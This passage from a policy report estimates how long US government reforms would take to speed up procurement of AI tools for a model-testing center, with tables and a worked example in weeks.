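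Offering several companies' models on a single platform would cut paperwork. US AI's platform lets agencies choose among approved models under one FedRAMP High authorization, according to MeriTalk. But the platform then becomes the weak point, and a government order against a developer would still apply to that developer's models on the platform.

### Timing and a worked example

The times below are rough estimates and assume that nobody sues.

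| Reform | Step it eases | What it needs | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional clearance | Agency's authorization | Department policy | Months |
| Authority ladder | Agency's authorization, mainly for tools with little reach | OMB or department policy, and new contract terms | Six months to a year |
| Longer-lasting or advance money | Budget timing | Appropriations law | One to two years |
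| Shared fund | Budget timing | Renewal by Congress, then a successful application | Months after renewal |
| Separate inference line | Competition with other spending | Budget request and appropriations law | About two years |
| Fees on developers | Size of the budget | New law | Years federally; 2027 in New York |
| Open-weight models on government hardware | Cloud certification, token contract and companies' secrets | Department policy, processors and engineers | Months |
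| Several suppliers | Continuity and companies' secrets | Existing contracts, with separate permissions | Months |

Suppose the analyst's 20-person team wants a coding agent for logs from an unreleased model. Security clearance, the developers' consent and the purchase can all proceed at once, so the agent arrives when the slowest of them is finished. The team then spends three weeks checking the agent against transcripts that people have already judged. The figures are invented and given in weeks. Each column adds a reform to those in the column before it.

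| | Now | Clearance graded by reach | Plus an open-weight model on the center's machines | Plus money and an order ready in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's authorization | 16 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Developers' consent | 12 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Funds and purchase | 9 | 9 | 14 | 2 |
| Checking the agent | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total wait | 19 | 15 | 17 | 9 |

Graded clearance shortens the authorization by ten weeks but the total wait by only four, because the team then has to wait for the developers. Using the open-weight model nearly eliminates the authorization, since no outside company receives the logs, but processors take longer to buy than tokens, so the wait grows by two weeks. The total drops to nine weeks only if the funding and the purchase order are ready in advance.

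Nine weeks is still about twice the 30-day window for examining a new model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposal to make testing by the center mandatory before release. A developer could still release its model if the center missed the deadline. If the window were 30 days and the team began its preparations when the model arrived, the agent would be ready about a month after the model's public release. To be ready by the release, the team would have to seek its permissions before it knew which model it needed them for.
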